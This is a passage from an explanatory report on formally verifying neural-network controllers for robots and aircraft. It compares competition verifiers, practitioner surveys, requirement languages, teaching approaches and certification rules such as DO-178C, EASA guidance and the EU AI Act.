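The property can cause similar trouble, because tools do not all support the same parts of VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, Agate could not read strict inequalities and SobolBox accepted only the old version of VNN-LIB. The engineer should also check that the property expresses the intended rule. A quick test is to run the verifier on a network that certainly breaks the rule, such as one that always steers hard left. If the verifier "proves" the property for that network, the property file is probably wrong.

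A claim about walls also requires equations for the robot's motion and its sensors. Closed-loop tools have no common file format, so an engineer who wants to try a second tool has to rewrite the model by hand. The engineer must also decide how much error to allow in the model's predictions. If the model predicts the robot's position a tenth of a second ahead, and recorded drives show errors of up to 0.8 centimetres, a limit of 1 centimetre leaves a small margin. A limit of 5 centimetres would be safer, but the reachable set might grow so much that the tool can't prove anything.

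### Licences, defaults and "unknown"

Licensing may be the next obstacle. According to their developers' descriptions, the top seven tools in the 2026 competition all involve commercial or closed software.

| Tool | Place | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | 2 | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | 3 | Closed source, free for academic research |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | Gurobi |
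| NNV | 5 | MATLAB |
| CORA | 6 | MATLAB |
| Bright | 7 | Gurobi |
| n2v | 8 | None |
| SuperSimple | 9 | None |

The competition's summary table lists no licence for Vibecheck or Bright, so they may need Gurobi only for some problems. Licence requirements are less of an obstacle for academics, who can get Gurobi for free, and for the many control engineers who already have MATLAB, a commercial program for numerical computing. A small robotics company that works in Python may have neither.

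The competition ranking is also a poor guide to how a tool performs with its default settings. In König's tests, the reigning winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 1,828 of 2,500 queries about small colour photographs, while BaDNB solved 2,332. On handwritten digits the order was reversed, with 2,247 for α,β-CROWN and 1,188 for BaDNB. These were older versions, but the reversal is large enough to justify trying two tools before spending days tuning one. α,β-CROWN's developers keep a separate version for the competition and tell people to use the main version for anything else.

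Running two tools need not take more computing time than running one. König calculated the effect of giving two CPU-based tools half an hour each per query instead of giving one tool an hour. For the colour photographs, the pair would solve 963 queries, compared with 915 for the better tool alone. For the digits, the pair would solve only 18 more than the better tool's 1,799.

The engineer may still get "unknown" or a timeout. The competition requires tools to supply a counterexample with every "sat" answer but no explanation for "unknown", so developers who focus on the competition have little reason to provide one. The engineer has to work out whether the property is false, the bounds are too loose or the time limit is too short.

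Suppose the steering angle must stay below 10 degrees, but the tool can only prove an upper bound of 14. The engineer can run a gradient search for a violation, then repeat the analysis on half of the input range and on a quarter. If the bound falls to 11 and then to 9.5, the tool has proved the property for that quarter, and splitting the rest is likely to work. If the search has already found an input that gives 9.98 degrees, the property may hold only narrowly, and retraining the network for a larger margin may be easier than proving the property for the current network.

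In closed loop, engineers can usefully compare the width of the reachable set with the spread of simulated runs at each control step. The analysis begins to lose precision at the step where the reachable set starts to widen faster than the spread of the runs. If that happens just as the robot reaches a corner, for example, the engineer can split the starting set according to which wall the robot approaches first.

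### What practitioners have said

These obstacles appear in the tools' documentation and test results. Surveys show which difficulties people report, but the largest one available for this report covers formal methods in general and predates most current neural network verifiers.

*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2018) reports a survey of people who work on critical software or have studied it. The revised version covers 216 responses, collected between August 2017 and March 2019 through LinkedIn groups, mailing lists and personal invitations. The invitation could have reached an estimated 20,000 people, for a response rate between 1 and 2%. About two-thirds of the respondents had more than three years' experience with formal methods, 72% had used them in academic roles, and 50% had used them in practice.

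Among the obstacles, respondents worried most about scalability, followed by skills and education, and least about keeping proofs up to date as a system changes. People with practical experience were more worried about scalability, while those without it, many of them students, were more worried about skills. Respondents also added three obstacles missing from the questionnaire: limited resources, poor fit with existing development processes, and a lack of convincing evidence of the methods' benefits.

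Gleirscher and Marmsoler conclude that respondents see formal methods as useful but hard to use. The evidence for both is indirect, because they inferred usefulness from respondents' intention to use the methods more, and difficulty from how tough respondents rated the obstacles. A respondent could like a tool and still rate scalability as a tough problem.

Of the 216 respondents, 36 had never applied formal methods in any field, and 26 of those said they intended to. Only nine of the 180 who had applied them wanted to stop. These answers are encouraging, but they may overstate future use, because stating an intention requires no commitment and people who dislike formal methods had little reason to answer the survey.

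Respondents had used formal methods least on dynamical systems, the equations that describe physical motion, and more of them planned to reduce this use than to increase it. Gleirscher and Marmsoler suggest that this is because most respondents were software and systems engineers, who seldom need such models. Even so, an engineer who wants to verify a robot may find few colleagues with experience in both logic and dynamics.

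In another survey, published in 2020, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol questioned 130 experts in formal methods. The experts most often named engineers' lack of training as a factor limiting adoption. Many of them teach the subject, so they know well what students lack but are also somewhat inclined to see teaching as the answer.

Research on robotics practitioners has mostly focused on testing. Afsoon Afzal and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from 11 organisations for a 2020 paper and found that the complexity of the real world, missing standards and integrating components made testing difficult. Afzal also led a later survey of 82 robotics developers, in which respondents reported problems with simulators, including unreliable software and the gap between simulation and reality. Formal verification also depends on a model, so these engineers would face the same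 gap when using it.

In a 2023 paper, Arut Prakash Kaleeswaran and colleagues studied automotive engineers at Bosch, who reported difficulty with formal notation and with interpreting verification results. In a second part of the study, engineers with knowledge of formal methods saw a model checker's raw output and then an explanation of the same counterexample. They were more comfortable with the explanation, but everyone saw it second, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the problem again. The study dealt with conventional specifications, where a counterexample is a sequence of named events, whereas a neural network's counterexample may be a list of 5,000 pixel values.

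### What tool developers assume

Developers of neural network verifiers make many claims about ease of use, but the competition reports do not describe tests with users. n2v is written in Python, which its developers say lowers the barrier to adoption. Tumlin and colleagues describe documentation that should make it easier to add new layer types and set representations to NNV, but this helps people who extend the tool more than people who want to check a robot. König runs tools with their default settings to approximate how practitioners would use them. This measures how the software performs, but not whether a person could install it or understand its results.

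These assumptions are plausible, and a language that engineers already know should help. But the survey suggests that better software would solve only part of the problem. Gleirscher and Marmsoler argue that conceptual difficulties contribute at least as much to poor ease of use as tool deficiencies do. Respondents who planned to reduce their use of formal methods rated tool deficiencies as their main obstacle, so poor tools may be why some people stop using formal methods, even if training gets them to start.

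### Requirements in restricted English

FRET, the requirements tool used for the debris-grasping arm in the previous section, tries to spare engineers from writing temporal logic. The user fills in a sentence with a fixed structure that states when the requirement applies, which component it concerns, and what that component shall do by when. For the delivery robot, one requirement might be:

```
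when person_distance < 1 the robot shall immediately satisfy speed = 0
```

This looks clear but contains a trap. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment at which the condition becomes true, while "whenever" covers every moment at which it is true. A robot that stops as someone comes within a metre, and drives off a moment later with the person still there, satisfies the requirement as written. The engineer probably meant "whenever", which corresponds to the formula

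□( person_distance < 1 → speed = 0 )

FRET can diagram a requirement's timing and simulate the requirement on example runs, which makes such mistakes easier to notice. It cannot check whether a requirement is strong enough. The debris-grasping team used FRET and still ended up with a formula that was true of an empty list.

Specification patterns offer ready-made formulas for common tasks. Claudio Menghi and colleagues derived 22 patterns for mobile robots from 245 mission requirements in the robotics literature. They are useful because everyday instructions are ambiguous. "Visit the dock and then the charger" could mean

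◇( dock ∧ ◇ charger )

which requires a visit to the dock with a visit to the charger at the same time or later. It does not forbid the robot from visiting the charger beforehand as well. A stricter version adds the condition that the robot stays away from the charger until it has reached the dock. An engineer who has to choose between two named patterns will at least notice that there is a choice to make.

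Language models can translate unrestricted English into logical formulas, but they may choose the wrong reading of an ambiguous sentence, and the resulting formula will look as polished as a correct one. nl2spec (2023) shows users how it translated each part of a sentence and lets them correct the parts. ConformalNL2LTL (2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when the model is too uncertain and should ask for help. Its guarantee depends on new instructions resembling those used for calibration.

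Even a low error rate per requirement can make at least one error likely over a whole project. If a model has a 95% chance of translating each requirement correctly, and its errors are independent, the chance that it correctly translates all 20 requirements for a machine like the debris-grasping arm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Published error rates go out of date quickly as models improve, and they depend heavily on how ambiguous the test sentences are.

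A more dependable approach is to generate two candidate formulas and have a logic tool search for a run that satisfies one but not the other. In the dock example, the tool could find a run in which the robot visits the charger, then the dock, then the charger again. The engineer only has to say whether that run is acceptable, which requires knowledge of the task but not of temporal logic. This works only if one of the candidates is right, so an engineer should still review the chosen formula for any requirement that matters to safety.

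Some systems hide the logic almost completely. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes Care-O-bot, a domestic assistant robot tested in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Users can create new behaviours by combining existing actions such as moving, speaking and showing lights. Researchers used model checking to help verify the rules behind these behaviours. Model checking is feasible here because the behaviours consist of high-level rules, so it would not help someone who changes the training data of a neural controller.

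### Simpler verifiers: n2v and SuperSimple

n2v is a new Python version of the MATLAB tool NNV, from the same group at Vanderbilt University. It works directly with PyTorch, uses a free solver for linear programming, and needs no commercial licence. Like NNV, it combines star sets, a search for counterexamples and an optional probabilistic mode.

In 2026, its first competition, n2v solved 1,677 of the 3,373 regular instances, compared with 1,991 for NNV. The difference came from proofs:

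| Tool | Counterexamples | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| n2v | 1,045 | 632 |
| NNV | 963 | 1,028 |

For an engineer who mainly wants to find failures, n2v is already a reasonable replacement. An engineer who needs proofs would lose more than a third of them by switching, at least on these benchmarks. The organisers recorded no errors for either tool.

Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple, a minimal verifier, partly for teaching and partly to estimate what a non-expert could achieve. It solved 1,551 of the regular instances (46%) without splitting any problem or using a GPU.

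The simple tool found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs. α,β-CROWN, the winner, found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The simple tool found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. A robotics team could reasonably start with a tool like this to look for failures, and move to a complex verifier only when it needs a proof that the simple one can't produce.

The 46% probably overstates what a beginner would achieve on a new robot. Other people had already exported the networks, written the properties and checked that the files worked, and an expert ran the tool. A large share of the instances also came from safeNLP. SuperSimple's result is better evidence of how much of the competition is easy than of how usable verification has become.

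### Rating systems to choose a technique

Verifying a whole robot also requires a choice between testing, model checking, theorem proving, monitoring and other methods. Participants at the Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems (ERAS) workshop in June 2024 proposed an aid for this choice. A sub-group of the 30 participants gave each of the workshop's case studies a score from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics:

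- openness of the environment
- risk, defined as the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability
- expected change in the environment, requirements and software
- software complexity
- hardware complexity
- perception complexity
- strictness of regulation
- uncertainty about the environment
- degree of human control
- how quickly a person would have to take over

The scores for a system form a shape on a radar plot, a chart with one axis per characteristic. A similar plot for each verification technique would show how well it copes with each characteristic, so engineers could choose a technique whose shape matches the system's. The sub-group also rated how much each system needs properties such as safety, security and fairness. Autonomous cars scored high on all of them, while the firefighting drone and a factory robot had much smaller shapes because their environments and actions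 are more limited.

The second half of the method does not exist yet, because the sub-group rated only systems. Farrell and colleagues suggest that runtime verification could suit high-risk systems and that bounded model checking, which examines all runs up to a given length, could suit complex perception. A monitor can block a dangerous command whatever produced it, so the first match is sensible. The second is surprising because many perception tasks have no formal property to check.

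Every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for change, so neither score helps much in choosing between techniques. Scores for take-over time and regulation varied far more. The risk score is severity multiplied by probability, so frequent scratches and a very rare fatal crash could get the same score, even though an engineer might accept testing alone for the scratches but want a proof about the crash.

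The workshop report describes the scores as subjective, discrete ratings, not measurements on a numerical scale. A system rated 4 for uncertainty is not twice as uncertain as one rated 2, so adding or averaging the scores would be misleading. Describing what each score means and having several groups rate the same system independently could reduce the subjectivity. The report lists standard scoring rubrics among its goals for the next ten years.

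The ten characteristics also leave out practical factors that may determine the choice of technique, such as whether the team has equations for the machine's motion, which file formats its tools accept, and whether anyone knows how to use a theorem prover. In its current form, the scheme is more useful for getting a team to discuss its system than for selecting a technique.

### What a roboticist would have to learn

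Most robotics engineers already know linear algebra and differential equations, and many have studied control theory. Fewer have studied logic or written a proof about a program. Computer scientists often have the opposite gap, so one course may not suit both groups. The following order builds on what roboticists already know.

| Topic | Exercise |
|---|---|
| Precise requirements | Write a rule for keeping a safe distance, then describe dangerous driving that satisfies it |
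| Bounds on a network | Prove by hand that ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) stays below 2.5 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1 |
| Using a verifier | Find a counterexample for an aircraft network and confirm it by running the network |
| Closed loops | Explain why a computed bound can grow while the real state shrinks |
| Certificates | Check that v² − 10d is a valid barrier for a braking car, then repeat with weaker brakes |
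| Models and monitors | Measure a robot's braking, correct the model and write a monitor for its assumptions |

Requirements come first because a tool cannot correct a wrongly specified property. The exercise on bounds needs only school algebra and shows how loose bounds lead a tool to return "unknown". Students who do this by hand are less likely to read "unknown" as "unsafe". Real hardware comes last in the table, but leaving it until the final week of a course would allow too little time for the part that most often surprises people.

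Aws Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains how to state properties of neural networks and prove them with logic solvers, intervals, zonotopes and related methods. It suits roboticists who want to understand how a verifier works, but it concentrates on networks rather than moving machines.

*Algorithms for Validation*, by Mykel Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, is closer to robotics. It treats the system, its environment and its sensors together, and covers temporal logic, searching for failures, estimating their probability, reachability and runtime monitoring. A Stanford course on validating safety-critical systems accompanies it. The book gives proofs and sampling comparable attention, and engineers are likely to need both, since many robots contain parts that no verifier can handle. Both books are available free online.

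The Vehicle tutorial takes learners from writing a specification to verifying it, and is a good way to practise stating properties in ordinary units. CORA has a manual and worked examples of reachability analysis, including for networks in closed loop, but learners need MATLAB. In a course, students could extend SuperSimple, because its developer deliberately kept the code short and documented it well. For example, they could add splitting and measure how many more aircraft properties it proves.

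### Evidence about teaching

Few experiments have measured whether learning formal methods makes people better engineers. The best-known one, published by Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson in 2002, compared 20 teams of undergraduates who programmed a scheduler for lifts. Some teams had learned to write formal specifications and used them, while the others used no formal analysis. The formal teams' programs were far more correct.

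Daniel Berry and Walter Tichy published a critique of the experiment the following year. The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so those who chose extra courses in formal methods may have been more motivated or able from the start. These students had also received more teaching. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that formal methods caused the improvement, but it shows that undergraduates can learn enough to apply formal methods to a small program.

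In Gleirscher and Marmsoler's survey, respondents with more experience of a formal method were more likely to want to use it again, and even a little experience went with a much stronger intention. A short course may make people want to continue, but people who already liked the subject may equally have sought out experience. Many respondents had used formal methods as students, and far fewer expected to do so in future. The simplest explanation is that they had graduated, but Gleirscher and Marmsoler also mention that some may not have found the methods, or the way they were taught, helpful.

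Neither study examined robotics students or neural network verifiers, so the order of topics proposed above is based on reasoning rather than measured results. A better experiment would randomly assign robotics students to a course on verification or an equally long course on simulation and testing, then give both groups the same faulty controller. Researchers could count how many real faults each group finds and how quickly. They should also include a controller whose proof is valid but relies on an incorrect model of the brakes, to see how many students in the verification group would approve it for driving.

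## Certification and adoption in industry

A company that has proved a property of its network still has to convince others that the product is safe. An aircraft needs approval from a public authority. Some machines need an assessment by an independent body, while the makers of many others may themselves declare that the machines meet the rules.

### Where a proof fits into an assurance case

Developers often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a claim about the product and divides it into smaller claims until each one has its own evidence. Suppose a network estimates how many more hours an aircraft bearing will last, and an airline uses the estimate to decide when to replace it. Part of the case might look like this:

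```
Sensor noise delays a replacement by at most 10 hours
 |-- Noise in service stays within 5%             <- sensor tests
 |-- Noise of up to 5% shifts the estimate
 |   by at most 10 hours                          <- formal proof
 |-- The proof covers the readings that
 |   occur in service                             <- data analysis
 |-- The installed network is the verified one    <- file fingerprint
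```

The proof supports one of the four smaller claims, and the other three need measurements and records. If the sensors are wrong by 8%, the argument fails even though the proof is still correct.

A regulator may also ask why anyone should trust the verifier. Aviation has a procedure called tool qualification for tools whose output replaces a check engineers would otherwise make. Qualifying a network verifier would be difficult while its developers keep rewriting it, so a small program that checks the verifier's proofs may be a better candidate for qualification.

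### Aviation software rules and neural networks

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. It sets a level for each piece of software, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers have to trace the code to written requirements and, at the higher levels, measure how much of the code their tests exercise.

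Neither check works well for a neural network. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), of the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, explains that individual weights do not correspond to requirements, and that tests can easily cover a whole network without revealing unintended behaviour. The network with a narrow spike from the first section is an extreme example. Its three neurons can all be off at an input of 0 and all on at an input of 1, so two tests can exercise every neuron in both states, yet both return zero and neither reveals the spike.

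Aviation has accepted formal proofs about ordinary software for years. EUROCAE's *Formal Methods Supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) sets out how to use them, but it applies only to companies that plan to use formal analysis, so proofs are optional.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing separate requirements for learned components. Its concept paper on AI describes learning assurance, EASA's term for what developers should show about their data, training process and trained model. Issue 02 of the paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with them. In June 2026 EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 (advanced automation).

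The concept paper is guidance, and EASA is developing binding rules separately. It published its first proposal for these rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it would not be enough to approve an aircraft that flies itself. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that the requirements will depend on how much authority an AI system has and how much it affects safety.

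EASA encourages formal verification but does not require it. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that EASA sets objectives, but no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use to meet them. Developers can therefore offer a proof, but they can't know in advance whether EASA will accept it.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

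A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft. Cofer's May 2023 outline of the draft, then numbered AS6983, has four stages: training the model, verifying it, implementing it on the aircraft's computer, and checking that the implementation preserves the verified properties. Details may have changed since.

The verification stage looks for unintended behaviour in three places:

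- **Generalisation** concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples.
- **Stability** concerns small disturbances around the training examples.
- **Robustness** concerns inputs near the edge of the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the developers designed the system.

Stability is close to what researchers call local robustness, and is the easiest of these properties for a verifier to check. Generalisation is harder because it requires a statement about the whole domain. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Arthur Clavière, also of Collins, presents a method for bounding generalisation error by proof instead of statistics.

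For networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, Cofer suggests that developers could justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, traditional mathematics, or extremely dense training and test data. A proof would therefore be optional even at the highest safety level.

### The Collins bearing case

The best-documented attempt to use proofs about neural networks as certification evidence is "Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance" (ForMuLA), a report that EASA and Collins published in April 2023. It studies a network that estimates the remaining useful life of bearings in airborne equipment. Ground staff use the estimate to plan maintenance.

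Collins also turned the problem into the VNN-COMP benchmark described earlier, which uses three convolutional networks. Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, present the estimator and express requirements such as stability and monotonicity as mathematical properties. For a bearing, the competition's three types of property could look like this (the figures are invented, apart from the 5%):

| Property | Example |
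|---|---|
| Robustness | If some readings change by up to 5%, the estimate changes by at most 10 hours |
| Monotonicity | If the signs of wear increase, the estimate does not rise |
| If-then | If vibration is very high, the estimate is below 100 hours |

Proving the desired properties directly for all inputs was too hard for existing tools, so Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, replaced each global property with many local ones, each centred on a recorded example from the test data. They combined over-approximate bounds with simulations that look for counterexamples.

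This leaves gaps between the examples. Suppose a reading is 1.0 in one recording and 1.2 in the next. Allowing 5% either side of each covers 0.95 to 1.05 and 1.14 to 1.26, so the proofs do not cover a reading of 1.1. The competition's robustness properties also let only a few of the inputs vary at once. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work how well the local properties represent the global ones. This affects the third claim in the assurance case above, that the proof covers the readings that occur in service.

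The project's main contribution was to show which certification objectives a proof could support. According to EASA, the demonstrations showed how formal methods and supporting statistics could help engineers assess data quality, stability, robustness and intended behaviour. In a later report on follow-up research, EASA said the project had identified formal methods as an "efficient means" to meet certification objectives. But EASA's summary does not give the number of properties proved or mention any product approval. It also says that the tools need to scale better and that the report does not recommend any particular one.

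Collins had a commercial interest in a positive result. According to Cofer's slides, the project's goals included getting formal methods accepted as a means of compliance and positioning Collins as a leader in the area. EASA's involvement makes the conclusions more credible, but the case is only modest evidence for more dangerous uses, because the network has no direct control over an aircraft and its inputs are much simpler than camera images.

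The follow-up project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), ran with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. It covered harder cases, including drone collision avoidance, speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection of aircraft. EASA says the final report will support its rulemaking.

### Road vehicles, robots and other machines

Rules for vehicles and machines treat formal verification in different ways.

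| Rule | What it covers | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in a road vehicle's electronics and software | Recommended for units of software at the two highest of four risk levels |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Road-vehicle hazards that arise without a fault | Allowed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Allowed |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Safety-related electronics and software in general | Recommended at the two middle levels, highly recommended at the top one |
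| EU Machinery Regulation (2023) | Machines sold in the EU, including robots, from January 2027 | Allowed |

The recommendations in ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 are for ordinary programs. They show that safety engineers already value proofs, but they do not specify which properties of a neural network a developer should prove.

ISO 21448 fits learned components better than ISO 26262, which deals with faults. If a camera system misses a pedestrian because of glare, every part may be working as designed. Much of the work under ISO 21448 is finding dangerous situations that nobody has thought of. A verifier can check a situation once someone has described it, but it cannot identify the situations that are missing. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI and calls for a safety argument, in which a proof can serve as evidence.

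The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment when machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. Whether a network with fixed weights counts as self-evolving is debatable. Robot manufacturers can avoid the question by using conventional electronics for safety functions such as the emergency stop.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must cope with errors and faults, and where appropriate their developers must protect them against adversarial examples. A proof of local robustness is relevant evidence of compliance, but the act neither requires one nor sets a numerical threshold for robustness.

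These duties will apply later than planned. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the EU Council approved amendments in June 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws.

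Aircraft and cars are exceptions, because the act applies to them mainly through their own regulations. EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the act's requirements for high-risk systems. The 2024 version of the act applied directly to machinery, but the act has since been amended, so robot makers should check how the amended version divides duties between the act and the Machinery Regulation.

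### Pilots, sponsorship and products

*Formal Methods in Industry* describes successful uses of formal methods on conventional systems in railways, chip-making equipment and cloud security. The documented examples for neural networks are mostly pilot studies and sponsored research.

In one pilot, Collins and Boeing engineers used the verifier Marabou to analyse a Boeing collision-avoidance network trained by reinforcement learning. Cofer reports that the network always turns away when both aircraft fly in the same direction and are less than 2,750 metres apart. But it does not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended. Finding such a failure during development gives engineers a chance to fix it.

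Much of the related work depends on public money. Collins Aerospace, for example, worked with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. Their aims included new verification methods for learned components and assurance cases that a computer can check. This funding shows that a government agency considers the problem important, but not that manufacturers use the results.

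None of these accounts describes a regulator approving a product based on a proof about a neural network, or makers of cars or robots routinely using network verifiers. Some companies may use verifiers without saying so, since companies seldom publish their internal tests. Aviation also offers few opportunities to use such a proof for an approval. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, published by Military & Aerospace Electronics, says that AI already supports many airline operations but still faces certification obstacles in safety-critical roles.

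### Should learned parts stay out of safety-critical functions?

One response to these difficulties is to use neural networks only where their failures can do little harm. Farrell and colleagues say in their workshop report that this may be a sensible limit given the current state of the art.

The main advantage is that developers can use networks without waiting for better verifiers. Cofer suggests that regulators could treat the network as a black box and rely mainly on testing when a failure would have only minor effects (level D). A separate safety system can also limit the harm from a network's mistakes, and Farrell and colleagues note that the nuclear sector already requires such systems to be independent.

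But a function can be more critical than it looks. The bearing estimator only advises people on the ground, yet an overestimate could leave a worn bearing in an aircraft. Pilots may also come to rely on advice they are formally free to ignore. A safety assessment therefore has to consider how people will use the output.

Confinement would also exclude networks from the tasks where they are most useful. An autonomous car has to detect pedestrians, and no conventional program does this nearly as well. Banning networks from that task would effectively ban the car. That might be right for some vehicles, but if the car would have been safer than a human driver, the ban would make people less safe.

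A rule based only on criticality would also exclude some networks that engineers can verify. Cofer proposes allowing networks with a few numerical inputs even at level A, if developers can show that they have no unintended behaviour. This seems better than a general ban, since verifiers can already decide, for example, all the standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks. A camera network for landing has far more inputs and no complete specification, so developers would need to combine it with other sensors and an independent backup, or leave the task to a pilot.

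### The ERAS roadmap

The ERAS workshop also discussed what would have to change for regulators to accept autonomous systems more widely. Its participants worked in three groups to fill in a blank roadmap, and Farrell and colleagues published the combined version in June 2026, with this list of deliverables:

| Within 10 years | In 10 to 20 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shared case studies | Languages for component contracts | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
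| Common terminology | Monitors generated from specifications | Broad regulatory acceptance |
| Standard scoring rubrics | Reusable patterns for assurance cases | Certified systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning |
| Evidence templates | Tools that work together | |

Engineers need common terms and case studies before they can agree on what good evidence looks like. Regulators could compare applications more easily if every developer used the same evidence template to report the property, the model's assumptions and the verifier's version.

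However, EASA's rules may be ready before the templates are. The first companies to apply would then have to work out for themselves how to present a proof, and whatever EASA accepts from them could become the template in practice.

Some of the technical deliverables could come sooner than the roadmap suggests. Network verifiers already share file formats, although closed-loop tools do not. Two researchers built a leading verifier in two months with an AI programming agent. Regulatory acceptance is harder to speed up because it depends partly on years of experience with systems in service. Farrell and colleagues do not say who should produce or pay for each deliverable, and they acknowledge that the roadmap needs more clearly defined deliverables.
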